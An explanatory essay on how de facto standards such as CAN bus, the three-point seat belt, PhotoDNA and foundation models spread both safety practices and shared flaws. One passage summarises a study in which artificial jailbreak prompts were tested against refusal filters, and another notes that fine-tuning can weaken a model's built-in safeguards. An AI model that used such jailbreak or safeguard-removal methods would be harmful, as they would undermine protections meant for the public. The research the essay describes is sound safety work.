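# How de facto technical standards spread safety practices and shared failures

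## What de facto standards are and how they spread by licence

A de facto standard is a technology that most of an industry uses because firms chose it, rather than because a law or a standards body required it. The VHS videocassette became one by outselling its rival Betamax. Some de facto standards, such as the QWERTY keyboard, have no owner. Often, though, one firm, the *supplier*, owns or maintains the technology and licenses or provides it to others. The firms that build it into their own products or services are *adopters*, and the part, program, protocol, service or model that those products contain or depend on is a *shared component*.

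A *safety practice* is a design feature, test, rule or routine meant to prevent harm. A good one can spread with a shared component to products whose makers never thought of it, and so can a flaw. Many products then have a *shared failure mode*, meaning that they can fail in the same way because they contain the same component. Outsiders who want to find the cause may need the supplier's permission to investigate. How far any of this happens depends a good deal on how the industry came to use one technology and on the form in which the supplier provides it.

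### Three routes to uniformity

*Multi-mode standardisation* (Wiegmann, de Vries and Blind, 2017), a review of research on how standards arise, sorts the processes into market-based, committee-based and government-based. In the market, anyone can develop a design and offer it for sale, and buyers' choices usually make one design dominant, though sometimes several survive. In a committee, interested firms meet under a standards body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and agree on a design before it goes on sale, but using it is voluntary. A government can write its own standard, or adopt one that somebody else developed, and make it compulsory.

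The word "standard" has a narrower meaning in EU law than in industry. The European Union's (2024) regulation on standardisation reserves it for voluntary specifications that a recognised standards body has adopted. Under that definition, a firm's dominant technology is not a standard, however many competitors use it. Industry uses the word more loosely. In 2024 the AI company Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to connect AI applications with outside systems, and the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* (2026) calls it "the standard".

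For safety, when designs are compared matters more than what the standard is called. Wiegmann and colleagues describe committee members comparing designs and objecting to them during development, whereas market competition selects a design after rival products are already on sale. They also rate committees as the most open to participation and market-based development as generally the least, since the designs are often proprietary. Governments fall in between because lobbying takes effort. An engineer at a rival firm who spots a weakness therefore has an obvious place to raise it in a committee but may have none in a market contest.

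In *Coordination on Formal vs. de facto Standards*, Belleflamme (2000) builds a mathematical model that assumes formal standards have higher quality and more legitimacy than de facto ones but take longer to develop. Belleflamme did not measure these differences, so the model is not evidence that committee standards are safer. Firms also keep using whatever is already on the market while a slow committee works.

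One technology can pass through all three routes. The engineering firm Bosch presented the Controller Area Network (CAN), which links the electronic units in a car, in 1986, and ISO published a standard for it in 1993, according to CAN in Automation's *History of CAN technology*. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Control of Air Pollution From New Motor Vehicles* (2003) then made a CAN-based protocol the only acceptable one for emissions diagnostics from the 2008 model year. Tesla's charging plug went from a firm to a standards body when the engineering society SAE International published a specification derived from it in December 2023. *SAE J3400 Charging Connector*, from the US government's Joint Office of Energy and Transportation, explains that the specification lets any manufacturer make and use the plug.

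Such changes of route are common enough that *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) treats them as a separate subject. A standards body may settle a contest that began in the market, and a slow committee may move faster when it sees signs that buyers are already converging. "De facto" therefore describes how an industry came to use a technology at a given time, and the description can go out of date. *Lock-in* tends to persist, however. It is a state in which changing to another technology costs more than each adopter is willing to pay alone.

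### What the supplier hands over

Strictly, a licence is permission to use someone else's property on stated terms. Some suppliers give adopters only that permission. Others deliver a finished part, a program, or a connection to a computer that the supplier runs. What the supplier provides determines how much an adopter can find out about the component and what the adopter can do when something goes wrong.

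| Form of sharing | What the adopter can see | What the adopter can change | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent licence | The published patent and everything in its own version | Its own version, within the licence terms and the need to stay compatible | The adopter; the supplier may be able to end permission for future products |
| Supplied part or compiled program | Data sheets, test results and outward behaviour | Settings, and whatever surrounds the component | The adopter, by replacing it; also the supplier, if it controls a program remotely |
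| Open-source code | All the code | All the code | The adopter, for its own copy |
| Hosted service reached through an API | What it sends and what comes back | Its instructions and settings, and sometimes the model through fine-tuning | The adopter, for its own product; the supplier, for everyone |
| Downloadable model weights | The numbers that make up the model, often without the training data | The model, including its safeguards | The adopter, for its own copy |

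Under a patent licence, no component changes hands, and each adopter builds its own version of the design. Two products can therefore meet the same standard and have little else in common that could break. A flaw in the design reaches every licensee that follows it, while bad soldering at one factory affects only that factory's products. Patent licences also bring disputes over money and control. Farrell and Simcoe cite research showing that patents disclosed during formal standard-setting end up in court unusually often.

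A supplied part resembles the other forms, although strictly speaking the adopter buys goods under a purchase contract rather than licensing a technology. Many carmakers, for example, bought airbag inflators from Takata before its inflators began to rupture. A carmaker that buys inflators depends on another firm's design and manufacture, competing carmakers install the same component, and none of them can examine the inside of every inflator without destroying it. A compiled program puts its adopter in a similar position, because the supplier has translated the programmers' source code into machine instructions, which a processor can run but people can read only with great effort.

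The comparison is weaker for repair. Inflators come in batches and age at different rates, and each car has to go to a workshop to have them replaced, whereas a supplier that runs a program on its own servers can change it for every adopter in an afternoon.

Open-source code gives adopters the most freedom. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review for governments, explains in its discussion of open AI models that open-source licences let adopters use, study and modify the material and put it in products for sale without asking permission. Adopters can also "fork" the code, or copy it and develop the copy separately. But when the original maintainers repair a fault, a forked or outdated copy stays faulty until its adopter installs the repair. Adopters may also be relying on code that nobody has read, even though the licence allows anyone to read it.

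An *API* (application programming interface) lets an adopter's software use a model or service that the supplier runs. Adopters of AI models can typically query the model but not alter it, though some APIs also offer a form of retraining, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). A developer that hosts its model can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). This control lets a supplier repair every product at once, but the supplier can also damage them all at once with a change that no adopter has tested.

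Model weights are the numbers that training sets and that determine a model's output. Once someone downloads them, the supplier loses those controls over that copy, and the new holder can retrain the model, remove its safety mechanisms and pass the result on. *MAIAM* makes this point while arguing against open release of the most capable models, but the technical claim is hard to dispute. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) had already drawn much the same contrast between API access, which a supplier can track, and downloads, which are difficult to trace. It also notes that ordinary computers can't run the largest models, which limits downloading in practice.

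"Open-weight" and "open-source" are easily confused. The *International AI Safety Report* reserves "fully open" for models released with their weights, full code and training data. If a model is only open-weight, its adopters can have all its weights without knowing what text it was trained on.

### One model in three products

Suppose a bank, a clinic and a carmaker each want an assistant that answers customers' questions. None of them wants to pay to train a large AI model from scratch, so all three build on the same *foundation model*, a large model trained on broad data and adapted to many uses. The term comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) points out that these models are so expensive to build that they have to serve many uses to recover the cost.

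*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes a supplier that does the "pretraining", which produces a general model from general-purpose data. Adopters then typically do the *fine-tuning*, which means retraining the model on data they have prepared to adapt it to a particular use. In the commercial arrangement the paper analyses, the supplier never hands over the model's parameters, and it charges one fee for fine-tuning and another for running the finished model.

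In the example, the bank fine-tunes the model on past questions about loans, and the clinic on messages about appointments. The carmaker skips fine-tuning and writes a page of instructions, which its software sends to the model along with each customer's question. All three reach the model through the supplier's API.

Before release, the supplier trained the model to refuse requests for help with making poisons. The three assistants inherited this safety practice and now refuse such requests too, although nobody at the bank has considered poisons. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists refusals and safety fine-tuning as safeguards specific to foundation models, alongside older tools such as usage policies and content moderation. Not all safeguards spread in the same way. Suppose the supplier also runs a filter on its own servers that blocks dangerous messages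 before they reach the model. The three firms benefit from the filter for as long as they use the API. A fourth firm that downloaded the weights would get the refusal training but would have to build its own filter.

The model also tends to misread dates, taking 03/04 as 4 March when British customers mean 3 April. The bank's assistant quotes the wrong payment date, the clinic's books the wrong day, and the carmaker's sends a service reminder a month early. All three have inherited a failure mode from the model, even if their mistakes happen in different years. If an update introduced the weakness and all three assistants began misreading dates that same day, the firms would also have *correlated failures*, which are failures that occur together more often than they would if they were independent. If most banks built on this model, banking would have a *monoculture*, meaning that most decision-makers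 or products rely on the same system.

The weakness may not pass on to every product. *The Cake that is Intelligence and Who Gets to Bake it* (2025) quotes Bommasani and colleagues as saying that all adapted models inherit the foundation model's defects. Elsewhere, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* is more careful. It says that similar training data might cause uniform failures in adapted models, calls for research on how far this happens, and allows that adopters can train out an unwanted behaviour. This more careful version fits the example better. The clinic's appointment messages are full of British dates, so fine-tuning on them could well fix its assistant, though it would not fix anyone else's product. The bank's loan questions contain few dates, so fine-tuning on them might leave the weakness in place.

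The clinic can establish that something is wrong by sending the model a thousand dates and counting the errors. But it can't tell from the answers whether the cause is lopsided training data, a late stage of the training, or a program on the supplier's servers that reformats text before the model receives it. Only the supplier can check, unless it agrees to an *audit*, an examination of a component or its supplier by someone who did not build the component.

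Whether adopters share a fault is separate from whether they can inspect its cause. The supplier might have damaged only the clinic's fine-tuned version while moving it between servers, and the clinic still couldn't see why it failed. If the supplier had published the weights, code and training data, all three assistants could still misread dates, but any of the firms could look for the cause.

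## How one firm's technology becomes the standard and why its weaknesses last

The bank, the clinic and the carmaker in the example above picked the same model mainly to save money, and none of them needed to know what the other two were doing. But with many technologies, other people's choices matter a lot. A product has a *network effect* if it becomes more useful to each user as more people use it. VHS owners, for example, could swap tapes with friends who also had VHS recorders, and they could rent films in that format.

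The films are *complementary products*, which people use with a technology and which make it worth having. An electric car's plug needs charging stations, and a car's internal network needs test equipment and engineers who understand it. Firms prefer to make complementary products for the technology with the most users, which attracts more users to it. A technology can also improve because people use it and report what goes wrong.

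*Switching costs*, which are what an adopter has to spend to change technologies, can differ a lot between adopters of the same component. The carmaker in the example could send its page of instructions to another supplier's model tomorrow, though it ought to repeat its tests first. The bank would have to pay for fine-tuning again.

### How an early lead becomes permanent

The best-known model of this process comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur, who set it out in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. Economists usually cite the later version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

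Two new technologies, A and B, do the same job. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and each makes one choice and sticks to it. Half of them, the R buyers, naturally prefer A. The other half, the S buyers, prefer B. Every earlier adopter of a technology makes it slightly better for the next buyer. With some simple numbers, where *a* and *b* count the earlier adopters of A and B, the values are:

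| Buyer | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| R | 10 + *a* | 8 + *b* |
| S | 8 + *a* | 10 + *b* |

At first everyone takes their favourite. Suppose the first five buyers happen to be R, S, R, R and R. Four people now have A and one has B. The sixth buyer is an S, who would get 8 + 4 = 12 from A and 10 + 1 = 11 from B, so they buy A.

In general, an S buyer prefers A when 8 + *a* is greater than 10 + *b*, which means that A must be more than two adopters ahead. S buyers therefore switch to A once it leads by three. (At a lead of exactly two, A and B are worth the same to an S buyer, and we assume the buyer stays with B.) R buyers also switch to B once it leads by three. Until either group switches, each new buyer is equally likely to move the lead up or down by one. The lead must eventually reach three in one direction, which takes nine buyers on average with these numbers, and everyone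 afterwards buys the same technology.

Before anyone buys, A and B are equally likely to win. If the first buyer is an R, A's chance rises to two in three, and if the second is also an R, to five in six. Any advantage A has gained over B comes only from having been bought.

In the model, a fault may also be discovered too late to change what people buy. Suppose researchers find a flaw in A that makes it worth 20 points less to every new buyer. If A leads by three, all new buyers turn to B. If A leads by 103, even an S buyer, who would have gained 101 points more from A than from B without the flaw, still gains 81 more and keeps buying A. To persuade that buyer to choose B, a government would have to offer a subsidy of more than 81 points. At a lead of three, a little over one point would have been enough even without the flaw.

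Safety can affect the result earlier, but only if buyers can see it and care about it. Say B is safer, and every buyer recognises this and values it at one point. R buyers now switch to B when it leads by two, while S buyers hold out until A leads by four. A's chance of winning falls from one in two to one in three. If buyers value the extra safety at three points, they all choose B from the start. But if they can't tell which technology is safer, the odds stay even, however large the difference is. The odds also stay even if buyers can tell but the harm falls on somebody else, such as a pedestrian.

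Arthur's model leaves out a good deal. A buyer's payoff depends only on earlier adopters, which suits a technology that improves with use better than it suits telephones, where later users also benefit earlier ones. If the benefits of further adoption run out, both technologies may survive. Arthur also assumed that the technologies were open to everyone and deliberately set aside patents and trade secrets. The model therefore has no supplier, the omission its best-known critics criticize most strongly.

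### How common is harmful lock-in?

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis accept that early choices can have lasting effects, but they deny that this usually amounts to a market failure. The early choice may have been as good as any other, or it may have turned out badly for reasons nobody could have known. They count an outcome as a failure only if people knew, or could have found out, that a better option was available and worth its cost, and still didn't take it.

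Liebowitz and Margolis think markets should rarely get locked into a worse technology when the mistake was avoidable. They use one of Arthur's examples, in which the first adopter gets a payoff of 10 from technology A and only 4 from B, although B would be better once enough people had adopted it. If buyers know this, they can choose B. If nobody knows it, choosing A is not an avoidable mistake. If only a few people know it, they can make money by acquiring B, subsidising its first users and charging later ones. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that, with 100 expected users, B's owner could profitably spend up to 2,090 on subsidies, against 1,450 for A's owner, and so could outbid A's owner.

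Sony had the American videocassette market almost to itself for nearly two years with Betamax. In the summer of 1977, RCA began selling a VHS machine that could record for four hours. VHS was outselling Betamax within months because customers wanted to record for longer.

Arthur found in the 1989 version of his paper that rational expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in worse. Buyers who expect technology A to win have a reason to buy it, even if they have little basis for that expectation.

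Liebowitz and Margolis are persuasive about qualities that buyers can see, but their argument gives much less reassurance about rare or hidden dangers. RCA's advertisement gave the recording time and the price, and any customer could check both. An owner who subsidises a superior technology has to recover the money from later users, who are unlikely to pay much for resistance to an attack that no one has yet attempted.

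A weakness can also last without any market failure. If moving everyone to a safer technology costs more than it is worth, Liebowitz and Margolis would say that keeping the old one is efficient, and they may be right.

### How Bosch's network got into almost every car

Arthur thought the most common real case was simpler than the model. People adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time. The conditions change, but by then too much other equipment depends on the technology. CAN, Bosch's network for cars, fits this description well.

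Uwe Kiencke, an engineer at Bosch, began developing CAN in 1983 because no existing network met carmakers' needs. According to CAN in Automation, Bosch mainly wanted to make new functions possible and the saving in wire was a by-product, although popular accounts stress the growing weight and length of the wiring in cars. Engineers from Mercedes-Benz and the chipmaker Intel joined in while Bosch was still writing the specification, so CAN had a likely customer and a likely manufacturer before it became public.

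Bosch applied for a patent on the Controller Area Network (CAN) in Germany in 1985 and later in France, Japan and the United States, according to the Eduard Rhein Foundation's *CAN Controller Area Network*. Bosch presented CAN in 1986. Intel delivered the first CAN chip in mid-1987, and Philips soon followed. Some of the earliest users made lifts, textile machines and X-ray equipment rather than cars. The first production cars with CAN were expensive Mercedes models. Trend Micro's *Connected Car Vulnerabilities Affect the CAN Standard* dates them to 1989, but CAN in Automation, the trade magazine All About Industries and the engineering paper *In-Vehicle Data Bus Systems* give 1991.

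CAN became an ISO standard in 1993, only after disputes with supporters of a rival network from the French car industry, and Bosch remained influential afterwards. All the published specifications had errors or gaps, and two chipmakers who filled a gap differently could have produced chips that couldn't communicate. Bosch prevented this by making sure that every CAN chip matched Bosch's reference model.

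Licensing helped CAN spread. The Auto Channel's *Eduard Rhein Foundation Technology Award 2008* (2008) credits Kiencke and a colleague, Siegfried Dais, with "license policy skill" in promoting it as a worldwide standard. Under the current terms for chipmakers, in Bosch's *Protocol License* (2026), Bosch charges a single fee of 2,500 euros for the original protocol and several successors, and another 2,500 for the newest version, CAN XL. It lists royalties only for the newer protocols, starting after the first 10,000 products, at 1% of the selling price up to 0.051 euros each. Chipmakers may have paid quite different amounts in the 1980s, but a royalty of about five cents gives companies little reason to design a competitor.

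Almost every maker of microcontrollers, the small computers inside machines, came to offer a version with CAN built in. When the Eduard Rhein Foundation honoured Dais and Kiencke, it estimated that more than two billion CAN connections had been sold. By then CAN was the cheap and obvious choice for an engineer designing a new control unit, since the chip already had it and every other unit in the car used it.

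### Why CAN messages carry no proof of sender

All the units on a CAN network share the same two wires, so every message reaches all of them. Each message has a label that gives its subject and priority but doesn't identify the unit that sent it. Receivers check whether a message has arrived undamaged, and a unit that keeps producing errors disconnects itself so that the others can carry on. These measures protect well against electrical noise and broken parts, but not against someone who deliberately sends a well-formed false message.

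This was a reasonable design in 1986. According to *CAIBA* (Wagner, Basels and colleagues, 2025), Bosch's engineers assumed that a car was physically isolated. The carmaker had chosen every unit on the network, and an outsider needed access to the wires to add another. Making units prove their identity would have used scarce computing power and space in messages that hold at most eight bytes of data, to stop an attack that hardly anyone had reason to expect. In terms of Arthur's model, buyers valued this kind of safety at about zero.

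Then carmakers connected their cars to the outside world. Wagner and colleagues cite a demonstration in which researchers remotely broke into the entertainment system of a Tesla Model S and could control the car's acceleration. Trend Micro adds that car rental and sharing now give many strangers legitimate access to the same vehicle.

In the CAN Newsletter (2023), the engineer Ken Tindell describes how thieves stole a Toyota RAV4 belonging to Ian Tabor, a car-security researcher. Tabor investigated and found people selling theft devices for many models from many manufacturers. Toyota had used sophisticated cryptography to protect the radio link between the key and the car, but the messages inside the car from the key's control unit to the engine and the doors had no such protection, and thieves exploited this.

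### Fitting proof into eight bytes

The usual remedy is a message authentication code, a short tag that the sender calculates from the message and a secret key. A receiver with the same key repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the result doesn't match. The tag is hard to fit into an eight-byte message. *CANTO* (2019) points out that a 24-bit tag takes up about 37% of the 64 bits available. Wagner and colleagues give 28 bits as an example of what carmakers reserve under Secure Onboard Communication, a scheme from the industry partnership AUTOSAR. Tindell describes a version that uses 32 bits, or half the message. Shortening the tag saves space but makes it easier to guess.

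If all the units hold the same key, any of them can produce a valid tag for any message, so an attacker who has taken over the entertainment system can still impersonate the brakes. Digital signatures would solve this, because a receiver can check a signature without being able to create one. But a signature needs at least 32 bytes, four times what an original CAN message can carry. Carmakers also have to create, distribute, store and replace the keys securely for as long as the cars are in use.

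Old parts limit the choice further. *Cyberattacks and Countermeasures For In-Vehicle Networks* (2020) lists weak processors and the loss of backward compatibility as the main obstacles to cryptography on CAN. A carmaker that reuses a window control from an earlier model can't expect it to check authentication tags introduced after it was designed.

Newer versions of CAN leave more room in each message. General Motors and Bosch began work on CAN FD in 2011, mainly to load software into cars faster, and it carries up to 64 bytes. CAN XL carries up to 2,048 bytes and entered the ISO standard in 2024. Neither helps a car that already has older chips, and Wagner and colleagues consider even 64 bytes too few for digital signatures. Their proposal adds one device to the network that alters each tag while the message is travelling, so that the tag is valid on arrival only if the right unit sent it.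 This requires changes to senders but not to receivers that already use the AUTOSAR scheme. Their prototype worked alongside real control units.

Estimates of repair time depend on the weakness. In 2017 Trend Micro expected that completely removing another flaw, in the way CAN handles errors, would take an entire generation of vehicles. Tindell is more hopeful about forged messages and thinks carmakers could add authentication to existing cars by updating their software. So some of the delay may come from cost and incentives rather than from the eight-byte limit, since the owner bears the loss when a car is stolen and few buyers ask how its parts communicate.

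Bosch made no avoidable error in the 1980s by Liebowitz and Margolis's standard. That is harder to say of a carmaker that launches a new model today with unprotected internal messages, because the thefts are publicly known and workable schemes for protecting the messages exist.

### Where industries are converging now

Electric-car charging in North America has moved towards one firm's design unusually fast. Carmakers already shared a plug, CCS1, which the industry had developed over a decade of discussion and field testing. The US government required it at the charging stations it helped to fund. Tesla opened its own plug to other manufacturers in November 2022, and SAE set up a task force the following June. According to the Joint Office of Energy and Transportation's *SAE Task Force Votes to Establish J3400 Standard as Recommended Practice* (2024), the government worked on an open version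 in response to decisions several carmakers had already made. The task force of more than 120 experts published its first specification within about six months. In August 2024 it voted to make the standard, J3400, a recommended practice, which is a more settled form that regulators can cite.

Tesla's stations probably mattered more than the shape of its plug in making the plug the standard. The stations are the complementary product, and Tesla is still building more of them than anyone else. *America Now Has More Than 80,000 Public Fast Charging Ports* (Kothari, 2026) reports that Tesla added 1,287 of the 4,106 fast-charging ports that opened in the United States in the third quarter of 2026, or 31%. The next largest builder added 378. Tesla also still sets the prices at its stations. *Tesla still leads US fast-charger growth* (Lewis, 2026) reports that prices for drivers without a Tesla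 membership rose by 15% in a year.

A plug is much easier to replace than CAN because drivers of cars with the older socket can use an adapter, which lowers the cost of switching for everybody. The adapters also need safety tests, but a draft standard for them appeared only around the beginning of 2024, after the industry had begun changing plugs.

Carmakers have other reasons to converge on the same driving software. Stellantis, whose brands include Jeep and Peugeot, has turned to Wayve, a British company that licenses its software to carmakers. Drivers gain little directly from other cars running the same program. But developing such software is expensive, and a supplier with many customers can spread the cost and, if its contracts let it use the data, learn from more driving. Arthur described a similar kind of improvement through use. Once a carmaker has chosen its sensors and designed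 its safety tests around one supplier's program, changing suppliers means repeating much of that work. Buyers can judge from a test drive whether a car brakes smoothly, but not whether it makes a fatal mistake once in a hundred million miles.

MCP, the protocol that links AI applications to outside systems, has a more direct network effect. The maker of a calendar program can write one MCP connection and offer it to every AI application that supports the protocol, and each application can use every tool that has such a connection. Both sides therefore want the protocol that the other side already uses. Because MCP is software, its maintainers can change it far more quickly than Bosch could change chips in cars. But they still have to consider the connections people have already written, and any security weakness they leave in to stay compatible can affect products well beyond Anthropic's.

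Foundation models themselves may end up with few suppliers for another reason. In *Old Moats for New Models* (2024), Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj argued that patents and secrecy would not keep competitors out for long, because knowledge of how to build the models spreads. But newcomers lack other things they need to make and sell a good model, including computing power, the capacity to serve many users, private training data, and feedback from existing customers. They also lack safety and governance procedures, so procedures that protect the public may also protect established firms. The economists expected a handful of companies to control the models while newcomers built applications on top.

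That forecast came with the caveat that it might fail if one large company released its models openly to weaken its competitors. Having few suppliers also doesn't imply lock-in. A firm that has written only instructions for a model can still switch suppliers easily, unlike a carmaker that has built CAN into every door.

Market share is also a poor guide to how many products contain the same component. A supplier with half the market may offer a dozen models, and its customers may stay on old versions for months. A much smaller supplier could leave more products with the same fault if its customers all use one model and receive updates on the same day.

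## How safety practices travel with licensed technology

A supplier can give a safety technology away or build protection into a component that adopters want for other reasons. It can also make safe behaviour a condition of the licence, or write down what it assumes adopters will do and leave them to do it. These methods differ in how much work they leave to the adopter and in what happens if the adopter doesn't do it.

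### Did the licence or the law spread the seat belt?

Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, designed the modern three-point seat belt in 1958. One strap crosses the chest and another the hips. They meet at a fixed point low beside the seat, which keeps the hip strap on the pelvis and off the abdomen. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015), a review for the US road-safety agency NHTSA, reports that Volvo made the belt standard in front seats in Sweden in 1959 and in the United States in 1963.

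Volvo let its competitors use its seat belt patent for free. In a 2009 press release, Volvo Cars said it did this "immediately", while Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin* dates the decision to around 1963. Competitors still had to pay for the belt and its anchor points in every car, and the licence didn't require anyone to fit the belt.

Few other carmakers adopted the belt soon afterwards, which suggests that the price of a licence was not the main obstacle. Bohlin (1981), in *Refinements of Restraint System Design*, recalls that until the mid-1960s almost only Volvos had it. By 1962 the Swedish road authority estimated that more than 60% of the country's cars had some kind of belt in front, most commonly a single diagonal strap. Another popular design had three anchor points but hung the buckle on a length of webbing, which made it simpler to install. Bohlin blamed that version for frequent abdominal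 injuries, because the lap strap could ride up. He worked for Volvo and was defending his own invention, but Swedish regulators took much the same view. Their rules of July 1966 excluded the rival three-point design, and also the diagonal strap for any seat next to a door. From model year 1969, Swedish law required an approved three-point belt in the front seats.

The free design was available for about ten years before American manufacturers put it in all their cars. They fitted separate lap and shoulder belts in 1968, when the first federal belt rule took effect. Kahane reports that only 15% to 25% of people who buckled the lap belt also fastened the shoulder belt. The government required one-piece belts from September 1973.

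Kahane reports that Volkswagen and apparently Audi, BMW and Mercedes had made three-point belts standard in the American market in 1968. They may have chosen these belts as a better way to comply with the 1968 American rule, which already required a shoulder belt if a lap belt alone would let a test dummy's head reach the frame above the windscreen. Their adoption may therefore not have been entirely voluntary, even though Germany required belts in new cars only from January 1974, according to *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*, an account by the German patent office (DPMA).

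The law seems to have been the main reason the three-point seat belt spread. Volvo's licence probably made the law easier to pass, because a regulator could require the design without making other carmakers pay Volvo. Lemelson-MIT also credits Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin's 1967 analysis of 28,000 accidents with helping to inspire the American rule.

Carmakers sometimes improve safety before a law requires it. American manufacturers began fitting stronger door latches in the mid-1950s, and SAE issued a voluntary standard in 1962, but the federal standard took effect only in 1968. In crash records that Kahane cites, a door came open in 43% of crashes involving cars built before 1956, but in 17% for model years 1964 to 1966. Drivers don't have to do anything to benefit from a better latch, whereas seat belts are a visible nuisance, and Volvo Cars admits that its customers were sceptical of them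 at first.

Even after carmakers had fitted seat belts, many people didn't wear them. About 11% of Americans in front seats wore one around 1980, compared with 86% in 2012. Germany made wearing a belt compulsory in 1976, but the share of people wearing one rose from around 60% to over 90% only when the government introduced a fine of 40 marks in 1984.

### PhotoDNA spread before any mandate

PhotoDNA is software that finds copies of known images of child sexual abuse. Microsoft announced it in December 2009 and donated it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for reports of such material (Microsoft, 2009). An online service uses PhotoDNA to calculate a signature, or hash, from the essential characteristics of each picture a user uploads. It then compares that signature with a list of signatures from images already identified as illegal. Nobody can rebuild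 a picture from its signature, so organisations can share the list without sharing the images. PhotoDNA can't detect a new image until someone identifies it and adds its signature to the list.

Microsoft licenses PhotoDNA, its image-matching software, free to qualified organisations, which have to run it on their own services and deal with the matches. By 2013 Facebook, Google and Twitter were using PhotoDNA or planning to, according to Microsoft's *Tackling Proliferation of Child Abuse Material with PhotoDNA* (2013). The Next Web's *Microsoft launches free cloud-based image matching service to help combat child pornography* (2015) reported that more than 70 companies and organisations were using it. The new cloud service let smaller firms send images to Microsoft's servers for checking instead of running the software themselves.

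In 2025, 37 of the 60 members of the Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against online child abuse, used PhotoDNA, according to the group's *2025 Transparency report*. Companies that join such a group are more willing than most to act against abuse, so the figures are a poor guide to services that have not joined.

British law now applies to some of those services. IWF's *Online Safety Act* (2025) explains that, since 17 March 2025, online services have had to follow the regulator Ofcom's codes on illegal content or use other effective measures. The codes recommend hash matching for some services, including file-sharing services of any size, but don't require them to use Microsoft's product.

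| Technology and place | Supplier introduces it | Adoption by others before a mandate | Mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-point belt, Sweden | 1959 | Rare until the mid-1960s | Model year 1969 |
| Three-point belt, United States | 1963 | Volkswagen and apparently other German makers, 1968 | September 1973 |
| PhotoDNA, United Kingdom | 2009 | More than 70 organisations worldwide by 2015 | March 2025, for hash matching or another effective measure |

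Cost probably explains part of the difference. A carmaker pays for another belt with every car, while a company that has installed PhotoDNA can check one more picture for almost nothing. PhotoDNA also works without any action by users. Hardly any company wants to be known for hosting these images, whereas cars without three-point belts were ordinary in 1965.

### Protection built into the component

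A supplier trains a foundation model to refuse by showing it many dangerous and harmless requests and adjusting it to be more likely to decline the dangerous ones and answer the rest. A misuse filter is usually a separate, smaller model that checks the user's message, the answer or both, and stops the exchange if it detects forbidden content. The adopter doesn't have to do anything, and no contract or inspector is needed to enforce the rule, because the model or the filter blocks the request.

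*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of such filters. Anthropic's researchers listed permitted and forbidden kinds of content and used AI models to generate examples of each. They used these examples to train one filter for incoming messages and another for answers. They tested the filters with 10,000 artificial "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The filters cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added about 24% to the computation needed to run the model.

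The company tested its own product against attacks it had generated itself, so the 4.4% might be higher against determined people. But a clinic would find it hard to do anything similar, because it would have to hire specialists in weapons as well as in machine learning. The supplier does this work once for all its adopters.

The supplier does not know who is asking a question. A hospital's poison specialist and a would-be poisoner can send the same one, and a filter strict enough to stop the poisoner will also obstruct the specialist. Some suppliers therefore make exceptions. Microsoft applies filters by default to the OpenAI models it hosts but lets approved customers relax them. A model's built-in protections can also weaken after it leaves the supplier, for instance when an adopter fine-tunes it.

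### Conditions in the licence

A supplier can also require adopters to do some of the safety work. This gives the supplier influence over parts of a product it doesn't build, if adopters want the licence badly enough.

Google has made security requirements a condition of licensing its Android apps. A phone maker can use and modify Android's open-source code freely, but it needs a separate licence for Google's app store, maps and other popular apps. To get one, the maker has to meet the requirements in Google's Compatibility Definition Document and pass a set of automated tests, the Compatibility Test Suite. Most of the requirements are meant to make apps work the same way on every phone. Others concern security, such as encrypting stored data and checking at start-up that nobody has tampered with the system software. A maker that fails can still sell the phone, but without the app store most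 buyers expect.

The same licence can cover what happens after the sale. In October 2018 The Verge reported on a confidential Google contract that required phone makers to provide at least two years of security updates for any model with more than 100,000 users. They had to issue at least four updates in the first year and fix known vulnerabilities within 90 days. If they fell behind, Google could refuse to approve their future phones. This is a strong threat, but makers still have to adapt and distribute each repair, and many Android phones have received repairs late.

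Google could defend both its update rule and its ban on unapproved versions of Android as quality control, but only the ban kept competitors out of the market. Makers that wanted Google's apps had to promise not to sell any device with an unapproved version. In 2018 the European Commission fined Google 4.34 billion euros, partly because of this condition. Google argued that incompatible versions would damage the whole system. The Commission replied that Google could have set technical requirements for phones carrying its apps without restricting what else a maker sold. The EU's General Court upheld most of the decision in 2022.

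The conditions AI suppliers attach mostly concern what people do with the model. Kevin Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) identifies 127 distinct restrictions in the policies of 30 developers. The policies vary a good deal, so an adopter that changes supplier may find that the new one forbids a product the old one allowed. Some clauses, such as bans on using a model to build a competitor, have little to do with safety. Klyman also found that developers rarely disclose how they enforce their policies.

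Model developers sometimes enforce their usage rules against adopters. In January 2024 OpenAI suspended Delphi, a start-up that had used its models to build a chatbot imitating the US presidential candidate Dean Phillips, and Delphi took the chatbot down. The chatbot was public and easy to recognise, and The Washington Post had already written about it. A lender that quietly used a model to reject applicants in a way the rules forbid would be much harder to catch, since each message might look like ordinary office work.

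When a supplier releases a model's weights, it can put similar restrictions in the licence. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption for Responsible Licensing of AI* (McDuff et al., 2024) estimates that around 40,000 software and model repositories had such licences by the end of 2023, including those for Llama 2, Stable Diffusion and BLOOM. These licences commonly require anyone who distributes the model or a modified version to pass on the restrictions.

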